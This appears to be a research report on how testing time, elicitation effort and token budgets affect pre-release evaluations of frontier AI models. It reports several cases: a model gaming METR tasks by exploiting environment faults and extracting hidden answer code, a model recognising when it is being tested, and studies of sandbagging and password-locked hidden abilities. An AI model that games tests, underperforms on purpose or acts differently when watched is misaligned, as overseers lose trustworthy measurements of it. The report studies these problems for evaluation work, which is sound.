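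The institutes expected real users to discover further techniques for improving o1's performance. They wrote that evaluations could reach clearer conclusions with more time, more resources, more agent designs and monitoring of the model in real use. The missing resources included computing and money, since the institutes had spent much less on running the models than it would cost to have people do the same tasks. More time without a larger budget would have met only some of these needs.

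### What METR concluded about later models

METR reached a firmer conclusion in a two-week evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025. It considered the danger that AI could speed up AI research more than tenfold and the danger that AI could gather resources and keep itself running outside human control. METR judged the model a low-risk improvement on GPT-5 for both.

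The argument depended on a wide safety margin. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then projected the fastest growth it thought plausible for OpenAI's models, which gave a worst case of about 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed that most reasonable versions of this projection would stay below 20 hours, a level it considered too low for either danger. Even twice the original estimate would have left the model itself far below 20 hours.

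METR also checked for under-elicitation. When it removed seven faulty tasks, the estimate rose to 3 hours 28 minutes. When it counted the model's successful cheating as real success, the estimate was 3 hours 50 minutes. It tried two other scaffolds, which seemed to perform worse than its own, but it could not run them on exactly the same tasks.

The conclusion relied on METR's tests and on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any technique known to improve the model's performance drastically, which METR did not verify independently. METR could not rule out a sudden break in the trend, and it did not assess whether people could misuse the model, for example to make biological weapons. Two weeks were therefore enough for a limited conclusion when the model was much like its predecessor, the tests were mature and the developer helped. METR had less to build on when it tested o1-preview, which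 did badly in METR's standard set-up.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had trouble getting a usable measurement at all. The model exploited faults in the test environment or broke the rules of the task more often than any public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

- Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
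- Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well beyond what the tasks could measure reliably.

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It did not attribute the problem to a lack of time, and running the same tasks for longer would have produced more cheating. Better tasks might have helped, because METR thought the wording of instructions could affect how often the model cheated. Rewriting tasks takes time, but evaluators can do much of it before the next model arrives.

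METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so it was more confident in its judgement about the danger than in its measurement of the model.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. In a statement it co-wrote for Anthropic's system card, Apollo reports that it found no instances of "egregious misalignment", meaning flagrant conflict with what the model's developers intended, in preliminary tests, and that the model often said it thought it was being tested.

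Apollo therefore believed it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. It expected these to take significant time to develop, and it decided not to provide any formal assessment. According to the statement, the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

Evaluation awareness made the clean result hard to interpret. To look for sabotage, a tester might place the model in a fictional workplace and see whether it takes a chance to do damage. A model that would do damage when unobserved may behave well if it recognises the test, and so produce the same clean result as a safe model.

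More runs of the same test would not solve this. Apollo would probably have needed scenarios the model could not recognise, or a way to measure how much recognising them changed its behaviour. Apollo doesn't say how long either would have taken or whether it asked Anthropic for more time. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it tested for less than the 12 days between first access and release.

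The UK AI Security Institute faced a similar problem with the same model and did report findings. In three working days, it found no case in which Opus 4.6 sabotaged safety research. The model mentioned being tested less often than two earlier Claude models did, in 2.3% of interactions compared with about 11%. But it was better at recognising tests. When the institute showed it two conversations and asked which was a test, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 62% and 72% for the earlier models. Apollo may have seen frequent remarks about testing because it used different scenarios and possibly a different checkpoint.

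The institute warned that evaluation awareness complicated its results. It had given much the same warning about Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), after eight days of testing. The longer test had not removed the difficulty, which suggests that evaluators need better methods as well as more time.

Both organisations were testing the model's propensities rather than its capabilities. Apollo's decision shows that a short test can leave a question about a model's behaviour unanswered, but it is much weaker evidence that evaluators miss dangerous capabilities in short tests.

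### How far to trust the evaluators

An evaluator's statement that it could not rule out a capability does not show that it missed one. Showing a miss would require evidence that the same checkpoint had an ability the evaluator failed to find. METR did not provide such evidence in its statements about o1-preview, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max or GPT-5.6 Sol. An honest evaluator might also say that it could not rule everything out even after six months of testing.

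Evaluators also have an interest in longer and deeper access, which would improve their research and give them a larger role in release decisions. They therefore have a reason to stress what they had no time to do, even if they believe what they say.

Outside evaluators depend on developers, which gives them a reason to be less critical. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. METR says the review of its GPT-5.6 Sol post did not change the post's conclusions or tone. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

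The most useful statements are backed by a measured change. METR's doubts about o1-preview deserve more weight than a general request for time because METR raised the scores with a few days of work and could say what was still going wrong. The account of the joint test of o1 also describes specific faults and repairs, but not how much the repairs helped. Apollo's statement contains no measurement, but it is unlikely to exaggerate the danger, since Apollo told readers not to draw any conclusion from its tests.

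### A serious finding within a week

CAISI's one-week cybersecurity test of Claude Opus 4.6, conducted with other parts of the US government, shows that a short window can be enough to uncover a dangerous capability. Anthropic reports that the evaluators gave the model hundreds of hacking challenges to solve by itself and also had it help cybersecurity experts with real-world tasks. They found previously unknown vulnerabilities in both open and closed source software, which CAISI planned to disclose to the software's maintainers.

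This was a large effort for one week. CAISI's analyses used tens of millions of tokens, and some sessions lasted several days. The team had experts available and a large collection of challenges. Software flaws also suit a quick test because an expert can often confirm one by making the program fail, whereas experts have no such quick way to check a plan for a biological weapon.

Anthropic doesn't say how many vulnerabilities the team found, how serious they were or how much the human experts contributed. If the experts did most of the work, the finding shows that the model can help a specialist, not that it can find new flaws alone. Either ability could contribute to severe harm, and either would be evidence that evaluators don't always need months to find something important.

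The case cannot show how often a week is enough, because evaluators can report only the capabilities they find. CAISI also tested Opus 4.6 on biology over one week. Anthropic describes the purpose of that test but gives no separate result, so outsiders cannot tell whether a week was long enough to answer the harder question.

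## Experiments that put more human effort into elicitation

METR raised o1-preview's scores with a few days of work but could not tell how much more work would have added. Other researchers have studied that question by keeping a model the same, or nearly the same, and improving the prompts, tools or training around it, sometimes with very large gains. The experiments provide less evidence about how long such gains take, because few of the researchers recorded their hours and none gave matched teams different lengths of time.

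### Ways to raise a model's score

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute, lists many of the common techniques. With fine-tuning added, they fall into four groups:

- Prompting changes the instructions. A tester may ask the model to split a problem into parts or show it a few solved examples. One prompt takes minutes to write, but finding a good one takes longer. METR (2024) spent a day or two on prompts for a raw version of GPT-4.
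- Tools and scaffolds can take weeks to adapt to a model. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon research.
- Choosing among several answers takes almost no staff time if a program can tell which answer is right. Otherwise somebody has to build a judge. METR trained one on 8,947 human ratings, which would be about 150 hours of work at a minute each.
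- Fine-tuning usually needs little computing. Collecting good examples for the model to learn from can take much longer, and none of the experiments below counts those hours.

AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and warns that methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. A scaffold that took weeks to build may work with the next model on the first day of testing, or it may need weeks of changes.

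### Early estimates

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put the gains from such techniques on a single scale. Their "compute-equivalent gain" is how many times more training compute a model would need to reach the same score without the technique. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the technique, and a model without it would need C′, the gain is C′ / C.

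Toolformer, one of their examples, is a small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing the training computing more than 20-fold. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the computing used to train the original model.

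Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the computing needed for the original training. The gains were often narrow, since a model that learns to use a calculator won't necessarily get better at anything else. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers and did not estimate human labour, so their survey shows that large improvements can require little computing, but not how long people need to make them.

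METR ran its own comparison in 2024 on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a server or answering a difficult science question using the web. With a simple scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of them. The June 2023 release, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, succeeded on 30%. METR then gave that release better tools, revised prompts and the trained judge, which picked the best of eight proposed actions at every step. The success rate rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

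OpenAI's further training improved performance much more than METR's scaffolding did. The gain was about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. Testers who receive a checkpoint from before this training could badly underestimate the finished model, even after weeks of work on prompts and tools.

METR thought there was still plenty of room for improvement, because it could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's restricted service and had not tried several obvious techniques. Extra scaffolding can also lower a score: METR ran two public agents with the same model, and both did noticeably worse than METR's own simple scaffold.

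### A plain agent on a hacking benchmark

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 security challenges at high-school level. Each requires finding hidden text, called a flag, by exploiting a weakness or working out how it was hidden. The paper that introduced the benchmark in 2023 reported that GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100. Google DeepMind later reported 24 out of 81 for its Gemini 1.0 model, and in September 2024 another team reached 72 out of 100 with specially designed interactive tools.

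Three months later, Palisade Research, which studies the hacking abilities of AI systems, beat all these results with a simpler agent. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) report that the agent solved 81 of 85 challenges (95%), excluding another 15 that were unsolvable in their set-up.

The earlier teams had used other models and slightly different sets of challenges, so elicitation doesn't explain the whole jump from 29% or 40% to 95%. Palisade's own runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o give a fairer comparison because the model is the same. In a set-up based on the benchmark's original agent, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 challenges in one attempt and 43 in ten attempts. In the improved agent, with no other model involved, it solved 79 in five attempts.

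Most of the changes fixed basic problems with the agent's setup. The original agent could see only its last five steps and the first few hundred characters of any output, and it often found a flag too late to submit it within its ten turns. The team gave it the full history and more turns, installed software it had tried to use, and made it write commands in a fixed format. They also had the model write out its reasoning before each action and stop partway to make a plan.

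No single change explains the improvement. When the team removed the changes from the final agent one at a time, it solved eight fewer challenges without the fixed format, three fewer without the plan, and three fewer without the extra software. A tester who had found only one or two of the changes would have seen a modest gain and might have concluded that little was left to find.

The score rose steadily over several weeks. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, later reported that the GPT-4o result took five weeks of elicitation. Neither paper reports how many hours people worked in those weeks, so a larger or more experienced team might have finished much sooner. The team also tried a more elaborate design that explored several lines of attack at once. It solved no more challenges than the plain agent, but only four remained unsolved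 by then, which left almost no room for any method to do better.

Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. Agents sometimes submitted a flag that belonged to a different challenge. When the team asked an agent to submit flags without solving the challenges, it got nine right, although seven of those looked easy enough to get without memorisation. Memorisation is unlikely to explain GPT-4o's improvement, because both set-ups used the same model, but it could still have raised all the scores somewhat.

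### Seventeen hours and 500 hours

Petrov and Volkov, also of Palisade, then invited outsiders to do the elicitation. In March 2025 they ran a 48-hour competition in which AI agents and human teams attempted the same 20 security challenges for a prize pool of $7,500. A week later, some of the agents entered a larger competition with 62 challenges.

| Agent | Reported effort on its design | First event (20 challenges) | Second event (62 challenges) |
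|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | About 500 developer-hours | 19 | 20 |
| Imperturbable | 17 developer-hours | 19 | Did not enter |
| Palisade Claude Code | Not stated; an existing agent with a new prompt | 19 | 5 |
| Palisade React&Plan | The agent from the 2024 study | 14 | 2 |

In the first event, one person did as well with 17 hours of work as another entrant did with 500. This person used two existing agents, modified one of them and repeatedly revised the prompts. Most of the revisions aimed to stop the model from guessing at flags, make it inspect a challenge before choosing a strategy or point it to tools it could use more easily. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, did just as well with a prompt written for this kind of challenge.

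The result is weaker evidence about the value of the other 483 hours than it seems. Four of the seven agents solved 19 challenges, so the event was too easy to show differences between them. The 17 hours also exclude other people's earlier work on the two agents the entrant started from. And the teams entered complete agents, which may have run on different models.

In the second event, the 500-hour agent solved four times as many challenges as Palisade's Claude Code entry. About two thirds of the challenges required connecting to other machines, and Palisade had not designed its set-up to do this. A week earlier, on challenges that the agents could solve locally, the entry had looked as good as any other. An evaluator who made the same mistake in a one-week test could report a low score for a very capable model, even though fixing the set-up might take only a few days once somebody noticed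 the fault.

Petrov and Volkov suggest bounties as a fast, cheap check on what a model can do. Many teams can work at once, so extra people can substitute for some calendar time. But the organisers invited nine security start-ups and none accepted. A developer may also be unwilling to give strangers an unreleased model.

### Improvement without a person in the loop

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) removed most of the human work from elicitation. The group, based mainly at Princeton University, tested how far an attacker with a small computing budget could improve a hacking agent without expert help. They used an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and held back 36 of the InterCode-CTF challenges for the final test. Before any improvements, the agent solved 58% of these in a single attempt.

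The researchers tried five methods: letting the agent make more attempts, letting it take more steps in each attempt, having it rewrite its own instructions after a failure, fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts, and having the model redesign the steps that the agent followed. With a budget of eight hours on one high-end chip, costing less than $36, the best method raised the score by more than 40% relative to the starting score, to above 81%. Part of that gain came from allowing more than one attempt.

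Rewriting the instructions worked best and beat simply trying again. Fine-tuning also helped, even though the model had only 33 successful attempts to learn from. Training longer on those 33 made its solutions less varied, so repeated attempts helped less. Redesigning the agent's steps took a lot of computing power and gave uneven results. Scores improved more slowly as the number of attempts and steps grew, and the group recommends that evaluators keep raising both until the score stops rising.

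A machine with eight such chips could supply that much computing in an hour, although some steps have to wait for earlier ones. The researchers still had to write the methods beforehand, and the agent could improve by itself only because it got automatic feedback on whether each flag was right. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) gives AI agents more of the job. They receive practice cases for another model, build a scaffold, study its failures and revise it, much as METR's human testers do. If agents can do this reliably, the rounds of revision that now take people days could become much shorter.

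### Scaffolds for newer models

Many people hope that stronger models will need less elicitation. Starace tested this on GAIA, a set of questions that require an AI assistant to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. He ran five models from 2025 and 2026 in three scaffolds each, with three attempts at every question. He published his predictions in advance, including that the most capable models would depend least on the scaffold.

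The results went against it. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, scored 28 percentage points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst, excluding runs spoiled by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures reduced the gap to 14 points. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the gap was only 6 points. The simplest scaffold also had different web tools from the other two, and Starace turned off the models' built-in reasoning to save money. A model that cannot reason at length may gain more from a scaffold that makes it plan, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use.

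METR (2026) found almost no gain in a similar comparison. It measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Companies had put a great deal of work into both products. METR compared the results with those from its own general-purpose scaffolds, which it had not tuned for any one family of models. When it resampled the results to allow for chance, Claude Code beat METR's scaffolds in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex did so in 14.5%. Allowing Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

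METR's adaptations of the two products were rough, and the products had been built mainly for work with a person who checks in often. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run in Codex by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. Hundreds of hours of engineering can add nothing to a test score if the engineers were working towards something else. METR's result also suggests that a well-tested, general-purpose scaffold already provides most of the easy gains on software tasks like METR's, at least for these two models. Starace's result is a reason not to assume the same for other tasks, and a team can guard against the problem with little effort by running two or three scaffolds it already has.

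### Recovering an ability that is known to exist

In all these experiments, nobody knows how high the score could have gone. Another group of researchers avoids this problem by hiding an ability in a model and then trying to recover it. Because they know what the model can do, they can measure how much of that ability a method fails to recover.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained capable models on two kinds of example. Examples with a password in the prompt showed a good answer, and those without it showed an answer from a much weaker model. After this training, the models performed well only when the prompt contained the password. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password, using the score with it as the ceiling.

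Fine-tuning on one good answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability to write code and solve mathematics problems, and a few more answers brought the score close to the ceiling. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter gives a model less to learn from than a full solution. Training on examples from one subject usually recovered ability in others too, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

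The method worked less well when the examples were poor. When trained on answers from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed the weaker one but often stayed far below the ceiling, however many examples were used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of some real evaluations. For example, Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier version of Claude.

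The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. This requires a way to check the model's answers, but no example answers. It recovered most of the ability to write code and to explain faults in code, provided the locked model was right often enough. It did much worse on mathematics, where the locked model rarely found a correct solution to learn from, and it failed completely when the model initially produced random text. The team could not get one common reinforcement learning method to work properly, so a tester's skill can limit the result even when the model has the ability.

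In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues made the hidden ability harder to recover. Besides password-locked models, they trained "circuit-broken" ones, whose internal processing is disrupted when the password is missing. Better prompts recovered the ability from both kinds on multiple-choice questions. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken model. A team that relied on prompts would have missed the coding ability, and more days of prompting might not have helped.

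A newer approach is to alter the model's internal components. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. They gave four open models the same 400 questions, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly. They then compared how attention heads, components that pass information between words, were active together in the two cases. When they switched off the heads whose links had weakened the most, the models recovered more of the suppressed ability than when they switched off the same number at random. Switching off the targeted heads lowered the models' scores under instructions to answer correctly by at most 1.25 percentage points.

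The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside evaluators rarely have. It also requires honest answers from the model for comparison. Researchers can easily get these when they have told the model to underperform, but testers who suspect a new model of sandbagging may have none.

Artificially hidden abilities may be easier to recover than naturally hidden ones. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to be good at the task before hiding the ability, which probably made it easier to recover. When they trained very small models with the ability hidden from the start, recovery took two to four times as much data. The experiments also leave out tools and scaffolds, which accounted for most of the difference on the hacking benchmark.

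Password-locked models are still useful for checking a team's methods. METR's guidelines suggest that evaluators try their whole procedure on one. A team could do this before a new model arrives, taking only as many days as the real test will last, and count how often it finds the hidden ability. This would give a direct estimate of how much a shorter testing window lowers the chance of detecting abilities hidden in this way. Neither Greenblatt and colleagues nor Niyigaba and colleagues timed their work like this.

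### How quickly the gains come

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of programming agents, hypothesizes that an agent without basic tools can do almost nothing, that the first few additions to its scaffold help a great deal, and that later ones add little to its success rate. The study doesn't test this hypothesis, which concerns the complexity of the scaffold rather than the hours spent on it.

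The experiments are mostly consistent with this. METR improved o1-preview within days, and 17 hours of work on existing agents made them competitive with one that had taken 500 hours. Later, METR found no clear benefit from replacing its general-purpose scaffolds with heavily engineered products. The main exception is Palisade's 2024 work, where the score kept rising for weeks. But most of the fixes were simple, and a team that already knew about them could have made them at the start.

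Skill and preparation seem to have limited these teams more than calendar time did. They needed to know which failures were worth fixing, and starting with a good agent helped. More calendar time helps mainly when rounds of repair have to follow one another. Fine-tuning on a few good examples is quick, but experts may need weeks to write reliable examples of a difficult biological procedure, and they cannot write any for a task that the model does better than they do.

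A score may stop rising only because the team has run out of ideas. The 72% on InterCode-CTF was the best published result for about three months, until a simpler agent reached 95%. METR's guidelines suggest having another team try to beat the first team's score, which would help catch such cases. The two teams can work at the same time, so this check need not lengthen the test by much if the developer can pay for both.

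Comparisons with published scores also tend to exaggerate how much a careful evaluator would miss. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. Among the full-text articles on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether the mode was on. Many published scores come from people who were not trying to find a model's limits. A developer's safety team usually is trying to find them, so its results should be harder to improve.

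### Benchmarks and real dangers

Benchmarks may be easier to improve on than real dangerous tasks. A hacking challenge has a known solution and a flag that a program can check within seconds, and the agent can start again from the same point after every failure. Wei and colleagues explain that real attackers often can't start again, since a few failed logins may lock an account or alert the defenders. InterCode-CTF was written for high-school students. METR acknowledges that it chose some of its 195 tasks partly because an agent had already solved a few of that type, which could exaggerate the differences between agents. If benchmarks are easier to improve on, a rise from 50% to 92% is weak evidence of how much more harm a model could do.

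The objection is convincing about the size of the gains. Two weeks of scaffolding doubled a model's success on school exercises, but that is little reason to expect the same gain at breaking into well-defended companies. METR, however, gives a reason why gains on dangerous tasks could be larger than the experiments suggest. Developers have already trained their models hard on ordinary programming and research tasks, so the easy gains there may be gone. They have put less work into dangerous tasks, which could leave more for an attacker to gain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders have reportedly used scaffolds to reveal greater hacking ability in some models than pre-release tests had measured.

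Real tasks could also take longer to test, even if the final gains are smaller. Testers can run a hacking challenge hundreds of times in a night and immediately see which change helped. If each trial takes a biologist a week in a laboratory, a month allows about four rounds of improvement. None of the experiments here measured elicitation on such work, so the finding that most gains come within days applies to tasks that a computer can check.

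## Token budgets, repeated attempts and long tasks

Testers can also raise a model's score without changing its prompts or tools, by letting it work for longer or try again. This mainly takes computing power rather than staff time, so a developer with plenty of chips can partly make up for a short testing window by running some parts of an evaluation at the same time. Other parts have to happen one after another, and these matter more as tasks get longer.

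### Why a larger budget helps

An agent uses tokens, or word fragments, to reason, issue commands and read their output. Evaluators usually cap the total to limit costs and keep results comparable. A run ends when the agent reaches this token budget, and it normally counts as a failure even if the agent was making progress.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* distinguishes two ways of spending a larger budget. The agent can make one long run, which gives it room to explore, notice a mistake and go back. Or it can make several shorter attempts, which helps if it tends to make an early mistake and not recover from it.

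One long run can succeed where many short ones fail. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break through "The Last Ones", its simulated computer network. No model that AISI tested could finish with fewer than 30 million tokens. Ten attempts of 3 million tokens each would use the same total, but on this evidence they would all fail.

Larger token budgets used to make little difference, because models lost track of what they had done or could not recover from errors. But in March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that, on hacking tasks, models released around November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed.

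### One success in several attempts

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 10%, that chance is 41% for five attempts and 65% for ten. An evaluator could therefore correctly report either 10% or 65% for the same model on the same task, depending on whether the figure is for one attempt or ten.

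Which figure is more relevant depends on whether the attacker can keep trying. An attacker who can see whether an attack has worked and repeat it freely has a 65% chance of success, while one whose first failure alerts the defenders has only a 10% chance.

The formula can mislead when p is an average over many tasks. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed tasks half the time, its average success rate would be 50%. With p at 50%, the formula predicts that six attempts would solve 98% of the tasks. But six attempts would solve nearly all the mixed tasks and none of the tasks the model always fails, so the true figure would be about 66%.

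More attempts would then be a poor use of computing, and a longer run or a better scaffold might help more. A model that "always failed" a task may still be able to do it occasionally, since METR normally runs each task six times. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts will fail all six about 74% of the time.

### How scores rise with the budget

For the March study, AISI and the security company Irregular each ran some of their private hacking tasks with unusually large budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and newer models gained more than older ones.

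AISI later extended the work to software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. The table combines results from both studies.

| Test | Change in budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking tasks | 10 million to 50 million tokens | About 8% of tasks solved only with the larger budget |
| Two software engineering benchmarks | 1 million to 10 million | Performance up by about 25% |
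| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions | 1 million to 5 million | Performance up by about 22% |
| Length of hacking task that the best models complete 80% of the time | 2.5 million to 50 million | From about 2 hours to 14 |
| HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark | Up to the usual budget | Every model levelled off |

AISI doesn't say whether the gains of 25% and 22% are relative or in percentage points, so they are hard to compare with the others. The change in task length is clearer. An evaluator who used the smaller budget would have concluded that the best models could complete tasks involving a couple of hours' work, instead of nearly two working days.

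Performance has not always levelled off, even at the largest token budgets. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens in its experiments on simulated networks and found that more tokens would probably still improve performance, especially for recent models.

Extra tokens help less on some other tasks. AISI thinks they help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack. This would explain why HealthBench scores levelled off. On METR's software tasks, too, giving Claude Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its result. An agent has few ways to check a plan for making a biological weapon, so larger budgets may help less there, but AISI's experiments did not include such a task.

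The March study had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, and AISI could not fully separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. AISI had given its agents a tool for compressing their history, and without it they might have benefited less from the extra tokens. The direction of the result seems reliable for hacking, because two organisations found it using different tasks.

Money is rarely a good reason to stop early. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000, which is a significant expense for a small outside evaluator but trivial for a company that trains frontier models.

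### What a rising curve means for a claim of inability

If a model's score is still rising at the largest budget tested, that score is only a lower bound on the model's ability, so it cannot show that the model lacks the capability.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase in tokens, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds around 5.4 percentage points. If the pattern continued, the success rate would reach about 35% with 100 million tokens and 55% with 1.25 billion. A run of 1.25 billion tokens would cost about $1,500 if AISI's highest cost for a run is scaled up in proportion, and many criminals could afford that.

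Nobody knows whether the pattern would continue that far, and a straight-line extrapolation must eventually fail because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. A developer who wants to claim that a model lacks a capability can raise the token budget until the score stops rising, or until the budget exceeds what a plausible attacker would spend. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" based on where the score stops rising. It is also working on ways to predict the results of large-budget runs from small-budget ones, which would be especially useful when testing time is short.

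A flat curve can also mislead. On "The Last Ones", a tester who recorded only whether the agent finished would have seen zero completions at 5 million, 10 million and 20 million tokens, although the agent may have been getting further into the network each time. Recording how far it got gives some warning. Even a curve that has truly levelled off describes only one scaffold, and performance could rise again with a better one.

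Irregular proposes a different guide, the cost per success, or the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high at small budgets, which produce few successes or none. It falls as the budget grows, then rises when most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is a sensible estimate of what an attack would cost. Testers looking for the limit of a model's ability should use a larger budget than that, because the success rate may still be rising after each success has become more expensive.

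Some published figures come from tests with deliberately low token budgets. AISI has used a cap of 2.5 million tokens to track hacking ability over time. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate how long a task they can handle. The cap lets AISI compare models, but a result obtained under it is weak evidence that any of them is safe.

### Time horizons of up to 27 hours

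Longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would take. The tokens needed grew roughly as the human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens, although individual tasks varied a good deal. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones that matter most for severe harm.

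*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the current form of METR's time horizon. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR runs a model several times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t))

Here t is the time a human expert needs, and a and b are fitted to the model's results. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which P equals one half, which happens when b log t = a.

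METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is now doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would pass 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks, within a year.

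These are hours of human work, so an agent with a 27-hour time horizon does not necessarily run for 27 hours. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent four times as fast would finish a 27-hour task in under seven hours. An agent that has been running for a whole day may be doing work that would take a person most of two weeks, or it may be stuck.

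METR also excludes work that people could easily divide. It counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, and 1,000 machines could solve them all in the time one machine takes to solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where extra machines help much less because each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

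Like any other test result, a time horizon is not an upper limit on what a model can do. The model fails half the time on tasks of that length, but it may sometimes succeed at tasks several times longer. If it has a 10% chance of completing one of these longer tasks, an attacker who can make ten attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Building and scoring long tasks

METR had been running out of sufficiently long tasks for most of 2026. The enlarged suite METR (2026) introduced in January had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

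The shortage made individual results very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally. The estimates had also become sensitive to the method of analysis. When METR (2026) corrected one mistake in its statistical model, the estimated time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

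The new suite has longer tasks, but Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of its human completion times are estimates. Measuring these times is slow and expensive. If METR asked three professionals to do a 27-hour task, it would have to pay for 81 hours of skilled work, and some of them might fail. One participant in the forum discussion *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* estimates that the human times for two of METR's earlier task sets took several researcher-years of work, and those sets are still incomplete.

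Errors in the estimates of how long people take on tasks affect the level of the time horizons more than their growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in those estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But including people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the difference between individuals could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, a 27-hour estimate could mean anything from about 12 to 62 hours, so a developer with a 40-hour safety threshold could not be sure whether the model had crossed it.

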